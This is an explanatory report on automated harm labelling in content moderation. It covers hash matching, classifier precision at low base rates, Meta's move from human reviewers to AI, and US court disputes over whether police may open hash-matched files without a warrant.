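# Human Review and Accountability for Automated Harm Labels in Content Moderation

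## How software labels harm and what follows from a label

Content moderation is how an online service decides what its users may post, store and send, and what to do about those who break its rules. On large services, software does most of this work. It scans photographs, videos, messages and accounts and gives some of them a *harm label*, a category such as "child abuse material", "credible threat" or "hate speech". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, according to its page *How technology detects violations*.

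The consequences for the user vary widely. A post may reach fewer readers, a person may lose an account that holds years of letters and photographs, or the police may receive a report that identifies the account's owner. Courts, hospitals and governments also use some labels, though the people there who rely on them had no part in making them. Services therefore keep some *human review*, in which a person examines a labelled item before the service acts, on appeal or in a later sample. People still disagree about how much review a label needs and who is accountable when it is wrong.

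### From upload to appeal

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a good example because Google has published the whole sequence it follows. Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a Google account. Software computes the file's *hash*, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. An identical or closely similar hash is a *hash match*. If nothing matches, a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely content is to fall in a harm category, may still flag the photograph. Someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score above which a label attaches or an action follows.

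Google has a person look at every newly found image before it acts. If the reviewer confirms the label, Google removes the file and sends a *CyberTip*, a report of suspected child exploitation, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that forwards such reports to the police. Google may then examine the rest of the account. The owner may get a warning, lose access to some products or lose the account. Owners who lose their account get a notice and can appeal. If the appeal fails, they can appeal once more with further information. Google closes any appeal after that.

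Google sent NCMEC more than a million reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2022 and suspended about 270,000 accounts, according to Jasper's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (2022). Facebook, Instagram and Threads together sent over 2.6 million CyberTips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Labels for hate speech or violence follow much the same process but lead to different outcomes. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that then determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. A company can therefore change what happens to its users without changing the model, by attaching a harsher action to the same score.

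The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, makes notice and appeal legal duties. *All DSA Articles*, an unofficial index to the law, summarises the relevant provisions. Article 17 requires hosting providers to explain moderation decisions to the users concerned, and Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal appeals system, though Article 19 exempts micro and small platforms from most such duties. Article 18 requires a hosting provider to notify the police if it suspects a serious crime threatening someone's life or safety.

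### Three ways to produce a label

Hash matching finds only content that someone has already put on a list. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, treats its two versions separately in *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). Cryptographic matching reports a match only when two hashes are identical, so a trivial edit to a file defeats it. Perceptual matching also catches near copies, and the operator has to set how similar a copy must be to count as a match. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the professional association for trust and safety staff, explains that people try to evade such systems by adding a border or random noise to a picture, or by slightly shifting the pitch of a recording.

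Meta uses three pictures to illustrate the risk of matching near copies. The first carries a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost the same, but two changed words make the headline true. A system loose enough to catch the screenshot may well remove the accurate version too. Even an exact match doesn't show why someone posted the file. In an example from TSPA, a human rights group documents war crimes with the same footage that a terrorist organisation uses as propaganda.

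That difficulty is smaller for CSAM, where most detection relies on hash matching. According to Jasper, about 90% of the imagery Google was reporting in 2022 matched known material. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the list of hashes. NCMEC offers companies more than five million hashes of material it describes as "triple-vetted" in an interview Google published, and Jasper adds that Google rechecks every hash before using it.

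Trained classifiers can find material that no list contains. People first sort thousands of examples into harmful and harmless, and the model learns to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier infers a rule from similarities among the examples people marked as harmful, without ever being given the policy itself. Such a model is fast and cheap to run, but changing the rules requires retraining it, and its score comes with no reason that a user could contest.

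Some language models instead judge content against a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content, and produces a conclusion and written reasoning. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new, the distinctions are fine or examples are scarce. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the time and computing power needed for reasoning make the model hard to apply to everything on a large platform.

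OpenAI addresses this by running the methods in sequence. In areas such as self-harm, a small classifier picks out anything that might be relevant, and a reasoning model then examines it, so "reviewed" can mean that one model has checked another. In some recent launches, this safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

### Errors and base rates

A *false positive* is harmless content, or an innocent person, that receives a harm label. A *false negative* is harmful content that does not receive one. For a given model, lowering the threshold generally produces fewer false negatives and more false positives. *Recall* is the share of all harmful items that the system finds. *Precision* is the share of labelled items that deserve the label, and is the measure that matters most to someone who has just been labelled.

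Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful. Meta estimates the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, though its measure counts views and so only approximates a share of posts. At a base rate of 0.15%, a million posts would include 1,500 harmful ones. A hypothetical classifier that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would label 1,350 harmful posts and 9,985 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 12%.

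The meaning of a published error rate therefore depends on its denominator. Meta reported in 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The denominator is all content, hundreds of billions of items, so the figure doesn't show what proportion of removals were correct. If the total were 200 billion items, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million mistakes. The following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

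The base rate is an estimate that depends on how reviewers label samples. Meta's estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and the company attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for its reviewers.

### Four degrees of weight

It helps to distinguish four degrees of weight that a person or institution can give a label when deciding what to do with it. This is a separate question from whether the label is accurate.

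The lightest consequence of a label is a *prompt to look*. Google's Content Safety API, which is free to companies and charities, ranks previously unseen images so that reviewers see the most likely abuse material first, but a person makes every other decision. Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* reports that the tool makes reviewers up to seven times faster.

A label may also serve as *one piece of evidence* that the recipient weighs with the rest. Google tags some files in its CyberTips as likely to be AI-generated to give investigators more context, and it tagged about 50,000 in one 30-day period. The company says it does this "without making a final determination" of whether the harm is real or synthetic. An investigator with other reasons to think the child in the picture is real can disregard the tag.

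With a *presumption*, the label takes effect at once and stands unless the person concerned shows that it is wrong. For example, a company may disable an account and allow the user to appeal. The burden of proof then shifts to the user, who has to produce context or documents, often without access to the account where they are stored.

A label is a *conclusive finding* if nobody checks it before it is acted on. YouTube comes close to this with its list of known abuse videos. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it removes and reports any content that matches the list. A later appeal may restore an account, but it cannot recall a report already sent.

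As that example suggests, a label's weight depends on its use. A platform can treat a label as a presumption while a detective treats the same label only as a lead. A label can also gain weight without new evidence. When Google rejects a second appeal, a presumption becomes conclusive within the company, regardless of the quality of the original match.

Ofcom's code on intimate images shared without consent ties what a service may do with a hash match to the evidence behind the hash. A hash is *verified* if someone had determined that the image was abusive when the hash entered the database. A first match with an unverified hash is only "reason to suspect", and the service must review the content. After that, or where the hash is verified, the service may take the content down as illegal without individual review if it has enough assurance in its matching results. People must still check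 an "appropriate proportion" of what the system detects, and for content that goes to review, the service must consider how a wrong decision would affect the user. The service must also re-examine the balance between precision and recall at least every six months and keep a written record of how it struck that balance. These measures took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom strengthens rules on non-consensual intimate images*.

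### The parties in the chain

Several organisations usually help determine what happens after an upload. The *maker of the tool* builds the matching software or the model, and may have no say in its use. For example, OpenAI leaves both the policy and the response to whoever runs gpt-oss-safeguard. The *keeper of the list* decides which hashes go on it. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation do this for CSAM, and Ofcom recommends StopNCII's database for intimate images. Google contributes millions of hashes to a shared industry database, and a mistake on a shared list can affect many services at once.

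The *platform* writes the rules and chooses the thresholds and penalties. It may hire a *contractor* to supply moderators, as Meta has done with Accenture, a consulting firm mentioned in Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The *reviewer* who opens the file may therefore work for a different company from the one named on the notice. After a CyberTip, the *police* decide whether to investigate and need valid legal process to get more data from Google. A *court* may later rule on the search, the charge or the user's claim against the platform. A *regulator* such as Ofcom supervises the platform's systems as a whole.

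### How far review had moved to AI by late 2026

Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. It said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would continue to play "a key role" in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police. A companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), says that people make the final decision on those appeals. That is a stronger commitment, since a person can play a role in a decision without being able to change it.

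The change then went faster than the announcement implied. In June the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that language models had already taken over half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. For certain types of content, the share was to reach 90% or more by the end of the year. Meta's announcements in March had given no percentage. These figures do not describe the whole industry, since Google's published procedure still requires a person to review every newly found CSAM image.

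By November, some of Meta's staff were calling the result a mess. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes Aisha Down of the Guardian, who reported "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also complained that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that wronged users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

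Both accounts could be true. An average can improve while results in some languages get worse, and "13% fewer" means little without the human error rate, which Meta's statement omits. Published test results would help. In March, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had welcomed the possible gains in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* but urged Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones and to accept independent oversight. Meta also has a practical reason to keep skilled reviewers. It trained the new models partly on human decisions in earlier appeals, according to heise online, and a company with fewer reviewers will have fewer such decisions to train on.

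## What a harm label claims and how much it proves

Suppose a service closes an account and gives "child sexual exploitation" as the reason. The user, the police and a judge may each take the phrase to mean something different. It could mean that a file matches one on a list, that the content breaks the service's rules, that the content is illegal, or that the account's owner is dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

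### Four claims in one label

A hash match supports only the first claim. How much it proves depends on whether the match was exact, which also matters in court, and on whether the original file belonged on the list. The match doesn't show how the user got the file or whether they ever opened it.

Whether content breaks a platform's rule depends on the rule's wording at the time and usually on context. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined harmless tweets that detection models had scored as highly hateful. One tweet asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans", so it was reporting an insult rather than making one. Many others were replies that may have been hateful, but the researchers couldn't tell without seeing the messages being replied to.

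Whether content is illegal also depends on jurisdiction. Meta restricts some posts that break a country's law but not Meta's own rules. It did so over 35 million times in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and over 27 million times in the second half. Automated blocking in Indonesia accounted for much of the drop. Conversely, adult nudity can break Meta's rules in places where it is lawful. Legality can also depend on facts that the content may not show. A photograph of a 17-year-old and one of a 19-year-old can look much alike, but the law in many countries treats sexual images of them very differently. Criminal guilt usually depends on state of mind too, such as whether someone knew what a file contained or meant a threat seriously.

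Calling a person dangerous is a prediction about what they will do, but most harm labels apply to content or accounts, so someone has to establish who was using the account. In one of Meta's examples, an AI system recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looks harmless by itself. If nobody notices a takeover, the real owner can be given a harm label because of the intruder's posts. Predicting what a person will do also requires facts about their motive, means and plans, and the prediction can go out of date. Meta says it is reviewing banned accounts partly to make sure it isn't enforcing policies that no longer exist.

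In an invented example, software labels 100 posts as credible threats. Of these, 90 break the platform's rule, a court would find 30 criminal, and one was written by someone who would have attacked somebody. The label's precision is 90%, 30% or 1%, depending on whether it is taken to mean a broken rule, a crime or a future attack. The police therefore can't rely on a precision figure that a platform measured against its own rules.

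### Precision when harm is rare

Most labels can be wrong even when they claim only that a post breaks a rule, as in the earlier example with a precision of 12%. A second example, with 1,000 harmful posts out of 1,000,000 (0.1%), shows which kind of error matters most. Base rates of this order are realistic, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

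Suppose 1,000 of one million posts are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them, which gives 950 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless posts, which gives 9,990 false positives. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged posts are harmful, so the precision is about 8.7%.

The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*, which is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags:

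precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the same base rate and recall, precision changes enormously with the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful posts but still flagged 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 9.1%. For nine labels in ten to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about one harmless post in 9,500.

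Odds make it easier to see how much a label adds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given post is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by *r* ÷ *f*, here 95, to give 95 to 999. The flag is strong evidence, but the post is still probably harmless because the starting odds were low. A second flag, from a check with the same error rates, would multiply the odds by 95 again and raise precision to about 90% if the check's mistakes were independent of the classifier's. A person who can read the whole conversation may supply such a check, but a second model trained on similar data may repeat the classifier's mistakes.

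Tests on ordinary posts give similarly low figures. Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, and had three people label each one. On average 0.7% were hateful, and among the four countries the share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The researchers then measured the average precision of publicly available models, which summarises precision across all thresholds. It was 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on standard academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

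Part of that fall occurs because average precision drops as harmful posts become rarer. The models also confused hate with rudeness. On average, almost a third of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each language or country were offensive but not hateful. The models are from 2024, and the language models among them were small, so the exact percentages are dated. But the gap between curated tests and random posts suggests that any benchmark in which harm is much more common than in real life may overstate how well a model performs.

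A more recent test also produced low precision. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd raters had called 7.6% of them toxic. Haiku flagged 65.1% of these and 18.8% of the rest, so by the formula, only about 22% of the comments it flagged were ones the raters had called toxic.

Meta reports much higher precision for its enforcement as a whole. In the third quarter of 2025, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, which Meta describes as about one wrong removal in ten. By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content that Meta has acted on, and the company calculates what share of it broke the rules.

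At such low base rates, a precision of 91% implies that Meta's thresholds and reviewers together leave nearly all harmless posts alone. But the figure is a global average that covers most enforcement actions, not all, so someone accused of supporting terrorism can't learn from it how often that label is right. It also excludes the violations that Meta missed.

The number of mistakes can also grow while precision stays the same when Meta acts on more content, as its *False Positive Volume* points out. At 91% precision, 100 million removals would include 9 million wrong ones, and 150 million would include 13.5 million.

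### Who decides which labels are correct

All these percentages depend on somebody's judgement of which posts are harmful. In Yue's news comments, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Most comments had four raters, so a comment that two of them called toxic counts the same as one that all four called toxic.

The way researchers combine raters' votes can change what they find. Yue calculated how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment above it is toxic. For the same comments, the result was 2.39 times as likely using all the raters' votes and 1.63 times as likely using one rater per comment.

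Training helps annotators agree. Tonneau and colleagues gave their three annotators detailed guidelines and had them repeat practice rounds until agreement reached a set level. All three then chose the same category for 93.4% of tweets. But fewer than 1% of the tweets were hateful, so the annotators could agree on nearly all tweets and still disagree about many of the hateful ones. The best models also failed more often to rank a hateful tweet near the top when only some annotators had called it hateful.

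A rater's own background affects labels more when the rater has less training. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared how language models and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labeled social media posts about US elections. The workers' demographics measurably affected how they applied the five labels, and they agreed especially little on subjective categories such as satire. The models agreed with one another more than the workers did.

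Models can nevertheless disagree sharply on particular groups and words. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on over 1.3 million English sentences that they assembled from interchangeable parts. A hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hateful phrases, usually followed by an incitement of varying strength. Positive and neutral sentences served as controls. This design let the researchers change only the group in a sentence and see what difference it made.

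On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for the moderation tool of Mistral, a French AI company. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's tool averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

Systems can give a sentence different scores but the same label, so Fasching and Lelkes also worked out the threshold above which each system applied a label. This appeared to be about 0.40 for OpenAI's tool and 0.629 for Mistral's, so a score of 0.5 would lead to a label from OpenAI's tool but not from Mistral's. For the general-purpose language models, the threshold for labeling a sentence hate speech varied with the group it mentioned.

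The systems differed on sentences that praise a group but name it with a slur. With slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Both results are defensible, because a platform may reasonably forbid a slur whatever surrounds it or give more weight to the attitude of the whole sentence. But a platform that buys one of these tools also adopts its treatment of such sentences, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

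The sentences were artificial and the language models date from 2024, so the study can't show how often today's systems would disagree about real posts. It also didn't test whether any system's judgments were legally correct. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports that they are now comparing the results with human perceptions and with US legal definitions of unprotected speech.

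*xList-Hate* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. It adds that people and models have different kinds of bias, because people's judgements reflect their background and group membership, while models' judgements reflect their training data and the aims of that training. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared models with human majority votes on tweets containing slurs, some of which the targeted group had reclaimed for its own use. Neither general-purpose models nor models built for moderation did consistently better. One OpenAI tool could not be compared directly with the human votes, because it scored harassment and hate, while the people had judged whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

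Agreement among models does not prove that they are right either, because models with the same bias would outvote a person who had read the comment correctly. Yue found that all seven language models in the study flagged too many comments containing the word "you". Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%.

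### If the system errs less than people do, should its label stand?

Companies that replace reviewers with AI can offer a simple defence, which is that the AI makes fewer mistakes. As an argument for letting its labels stand, this needs four premises:

1. The system makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers in tests.
2. The tests use a sound standard of what counts as a mistake.
3. The average result holds for the kind of post in question.
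4. A decision-maker that errs less should not have its decisions reviewed by one that errs more.

The conclusion is that the label should stand without human review.

For Meta, the public evidence is a figure of 13% fewer mistakes, from a November statement that Harrison Dupré quotes. The same figure appeared in a June Financial Times story, which The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises. By then, according to heise online, Meta had told staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Outsiders therefore can't tell which model the figure applies to, or whether Meta has repeated the test since.

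Taken at face value, the result is a real but modest improvement. Whatever the human error rate was, 13% fewer mistakes leaves 87 for every 100 that people would have made. If review was worthwhile at the human error rate, it is probably still worthwhile at this lower one.

The employees' complaints about nuance and languages other than English don't include error counts, so they can't refute an average. They do suggest where to look for the remaining mistakes. Some insiders also say the company lacks adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies.

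Deciding what counts as a correct label is harder than counting errors. Meta acknowledges that the people who label its precision samples sometimes err, and it may have two people check a sample, with a third to break any tie. If the correct answer is whatever most trained reviewers would say, a model trained on reviewers' past decisions has a built-in advantage over any one of them, because it learns to predict the majority and individual reviewers sometimes dissent. A lower error rate would show that the model reproduces the company's usual judgement very well. A user who thinks that judgement misreads a dialect or a joke would have no reason to accept the result. Meta has also started to use AI to help measure how common violations are, so software now helps set the standard of correctness.

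The average could hide a large loss for some users. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that human reviewers err on 10% of posts in every language. A new system errs on 8% of posts in the languages that account for 90% of posts, and on 15% in the others. Its overall error rate would be 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but users of the less common languages would face 50% more mistakes than before.

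There is some evidence of such gaps. When Tonneau and colleagues tested models on random tweets, the best average precision averaged 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Meta says its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, far beyond the roughly 80 languages it covered before, but it has not published error rates for each language. Aswad and colleagues warn that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly.

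A higher overall agreement score also doesn't guarantee that a model's labels will show the right pattern. Yue compared two models after setting both to flag as many comments as the crowd did. Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma, but it wrongly showed toxicity rising as a conversation went deeper, whereas Gemma, like the crowd, showed it falling. Deeper replies contain the word "you" more often, so Haiku's mistakes were concentrated there. Clustered mistakes can reverse a pattern that evenly spread mistakes would only weaken, and on a platform they can just as easily cluster on a dialect or a subject.

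A model that misunderstands a phrase can also mislabel every post that contains it, whereas a human reviewer's mistake affects one queue and a colleague may correct it on appeal. An appeal to the same model would usually produce the same label unless someone supplied new information. When Yue had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments, only 2.4% of its flags changed.

Defenders of automation can answer that repeated mistakes are easier to find and fix. A company can correct one model for everyone at once, while retraining thousands of reviewers takes far longer and works unevenly. Yue's work supports the claim that such mistakes are easier to find, since an experiment with pronouns exposed the bias, but fixing it was harder. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise in toxicity. Making Haiku flag fewer comments did not remove the false rise, and showing Haiku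 the comment that each reply answered made it larger. Yue also needed human labels for the same comments to recognise the bias.

Another reply is that people are inconsistent too, and *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* confirms this. Two users who post the same joke may get different decisions because one reviewer was tired or came from another country. An AI system might treat both alike, and Meta argues that AI helps the company apply human judgement more consistently across billions of posts. Equal treatment is a serious advantage for anyone who thinks moderation should resemble law.

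In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) doubt that language models apply one rule to all. They draw on legal theory, in which a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, settles the important questions in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves them to whoever applies it. Facebook's written policy on hate speech became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025. But a language model enforcing it weighs many features of each post at once, as a judge might when applying a standard, and does so without a judge's reasoning about the interests at stake.

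Keydar and colleagues call the outcome "rules by the millions", meaning a vast number of tiny rules that nobody wrote down and users can't consult. A company could train the model to follow the written policy more literally, but the model would lose much of the sensitivity to context that made it attractive. Their argument is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure how often the hidden rules depart from the written ones. The shifting thresholds that Fasching and Lelkes found are at least consistent with the argument. A model may give the same answer to the same post every time and still apply different thresholds to posts about different groups.

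A reviewer who is less accurate than an automated system can still improve its results if the two make different mistakes. The practical choice is between the system alone and the system followed by a person, so comparing the system with a person working alone does not show whether review helps. The reviewer may also have facts that the system lacked, such as the age of the person in a photograph or the message that a reply answered. A reviewer who sees only the post and the score, and who makes the same mistakes as the model, will add little. Experiments are needed to show whether reviewers improve results in practice.

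Accuracy is a good reason to let software choose what moderators see first, since human review is expensive. Using the best models they tested, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that moderators who reviewed the most suspicious 1% of a day's tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. To catch more than 80%, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English alone came to 5.1 million a day.

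## Whether police may treat an automated match as if a person had looked

When Google's software matches an upload to a known abuse image, Google's staff may never open the user's copy. The file still goes to the police with the CyberTip, and the officer who opens it may be the first person besides the user to see that copy. This is a legal problem in the United States because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to open someone's private files. To get one, they must show a judge *probable cause*, a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search.

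US courts disagree about whether a match by Google's software allows police to open a file without a warrant. Google itself needs no warrant, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it.

### The private search rule

In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight carrier opened a damaged parcel, found plastic bags of white powder, and called a federal drug agent, who examined the contents without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the agent had not invaded anyone's privacy, because the employees had already seen what was inside and it was a "virtual certainty" that the parcel held nothing else important. Under this *private search rule*, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they learn nothing significant beyond what the private party had already learned.

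*Walter v. United States* (1980) shows a limit of the private-search rule. A package of films was delivered to the wrong address, and the people who opened it read the explicit labels but did not watch the films. Federal agents then watched them without a warrant. A divided Supreme Court held that the agents had gone beyond the private search and needed a warrant, even though the labels left little doubt about what the films showed.

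### Has anyone searched the file?

With a hash match, an employee has reviewed a copy of the file, but that copy came from someone else's account, and the review may have happened years earlier. Six regional federal appeals courts have split evenly on whether police may rely on that earlier review.

The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) and the Eleventh in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026) held that police need no warrant. Wisconsin's Supreme Court agreed in *State v. Gasper* (January 2026). The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Second in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth in *United States v. Lowers* (March 2026) held that police do need one. Officers in Florida and New York can therefore receive the same report from Google, and only those in New York would need a warrant.

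In Brillhart's case, Google reported four files. Its employees had looked at three of them, and the fourth was a hash match. A police officer in Fort Myers opened all four without a warrant. She understood that someone at Google had once viewed an identical file and judged it to be child pornography. Newsom (2026), in *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart*, defends the search by dividing Google's process into two steps. An employee first views a file, classifies it and adds its hash to the database. Software later finds the same hash in another account. Newsom argues that the software only saves a second person from having to confirm the first person's conclusion, and that it is less likely than a person comparing by eye to mistake one image for another.

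The judges who require a warrant compare a file to a sealed envelope and a match to the film labels in *Walter*. Those labels indicated what kind of film to expect but did not entitle the agents to watch it. Newsom answers that a hash differs from a label because software computes it from the image's own data, while a label is a person's description of a film.

They also point out that an officer who opens the file learns more than the report contained. In *Wilson*, the tip had given only a category, but the police could describe the victim and the sexual acts. Newsom replies that the rule limits which files the police may open, not how closely they may look. An earlier Eleventh Circuit decision let an agent study a video that a private person had already watched, but not a second video that the person had never played. The limit applies to hash matches too. In *United States v. Ackerman*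 (2016), AOL's software had found a hash match for one of an email's four attachments, but NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that this went further than AOL's search.

Their third reason is that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. A suspect can't object when police search a stranger's files, so an employee viewing a stranger's copy of the same file shouldn't reduce the suspect's privacy. Newsom thinks the match itself connects that viewing to the suspect, because it shows that the same file is in the suspect's account.

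### What the odds do and don't cover

Much of the case for allowing the search rests on the accuracy of hash matching. *Miller* quotes a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different files sharing a hash at less than one in a billion. That figure covers only accidental matches. Since 2004, cryptographers have known how to deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, the type apparently used in *Brillhart*, though it is much harder to make a new file match a hash already on a list. For ordinary uploads, an exact match is about the strongest evidence available that two files are identical.

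But the odds cover only whether two files are the same. The judgment that the listed file is illegal comes from the employee who classified it. If, hypothetically, one hash in 1,000 were on the list by mistake, such mistakes would be at least a million times more common than accidental matches. Nobody can turn a hash's 32 characters back into a photograph, so Newsom goes too far in saying that a hash "is the content". Everything the police know about what the picture shows comes from the person who viewed the earlier copy.

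In a concurring opinion included in LAW.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), Chief Judge Brennan argues that an error in the original classification wouldn't matter, because the private search has already ended any expectation of privacy. This argument works for the user whose file the employee opened, but for a later user whose copy nobody has opened, it assumes that the earlier search ended that user's expectation of privacy too, which is the point in dispute.

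The disagreement is about why the search in *Jacobsen* was lawful. If the reason was that the agent could be almost certain what he would find, an exact match is at least as good. But a match to someone else's file is not enough if the search was lawful because people had already opened that particular parcel. Justice Crawford of Wisconsin took the second view in *Gasper*, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). She compared a match to a tip about a drug house, where the police still need a warrant to go in and check, however reliable the informant.

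That comparison is persuasive, since being sure of what is behind a door doesn't ordinarily entitle police to open it. But opening an exactly matched file is a very narrow intrusion, and if the list is right, the officer sees only contraband. Getting a warrant also takes time, and Google alone sent over half a million CyberTips in 2020, though not all of them rested on unviewed matches. The benefit of requiring a warrant is that a judge examines the basis for the label before an officer acts on it.

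### Arguments that would make the match irrelevant

Some judges would settle these cases without deciding whether an automated match counts as a person having looked, because users agree to let companies scan their files. The Seventh Circuit took this approach in May 2026. As the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026) explains, the defendant had accepted a cloud storage company's terms, which allowed it to review stored data. Senior Judge Randolph reached a similar conclusion in his concurrence to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (July 2026). Google had told Johnson that it would look for child pornography and report it, so in Randolph's view Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in those files.

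Randolph adds that it doesn't matter that no human looked, since police also rely on sniffer dogs to find drugs in closed containers. The analogy is a good defence of scanning but a weaker one of opening the file, because a dog's alert to a suitcase normally gives police grounds to seek a warrant rather than permission to open it.

In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit rejected the argument from terms of service. The judges reasoned that a user who knows Google might look does not therefore expect the government to look, according to *Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026). The Supreme Court gave this side some support in June 2026 with *Chatrie v. United States*. Law360's *Justices Clarify Geofence Warrant Standards* reports that the Court held that police carry out a search when they compel a technology company to turn over users' location data. The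 Court also said that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Blocker's lawyers rely on that passage in asking the Court to hear his case (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). However, *Chatrie* concerned location records, which a phone produces whether or not its owner thinks about them, while Randolph stresses that people choose to upload images.

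Defendants can argue that Google acts for the government when it scans accounts, which would make the scan itself subject to the Fourth Amendment. Wisconsin's Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *State v. Rauch Sharak*, Courthouse News reports. Federal law requires a company to report abuse material once it knows of it, but does not require the company to search for it.

### An exact match, a near match and a new image

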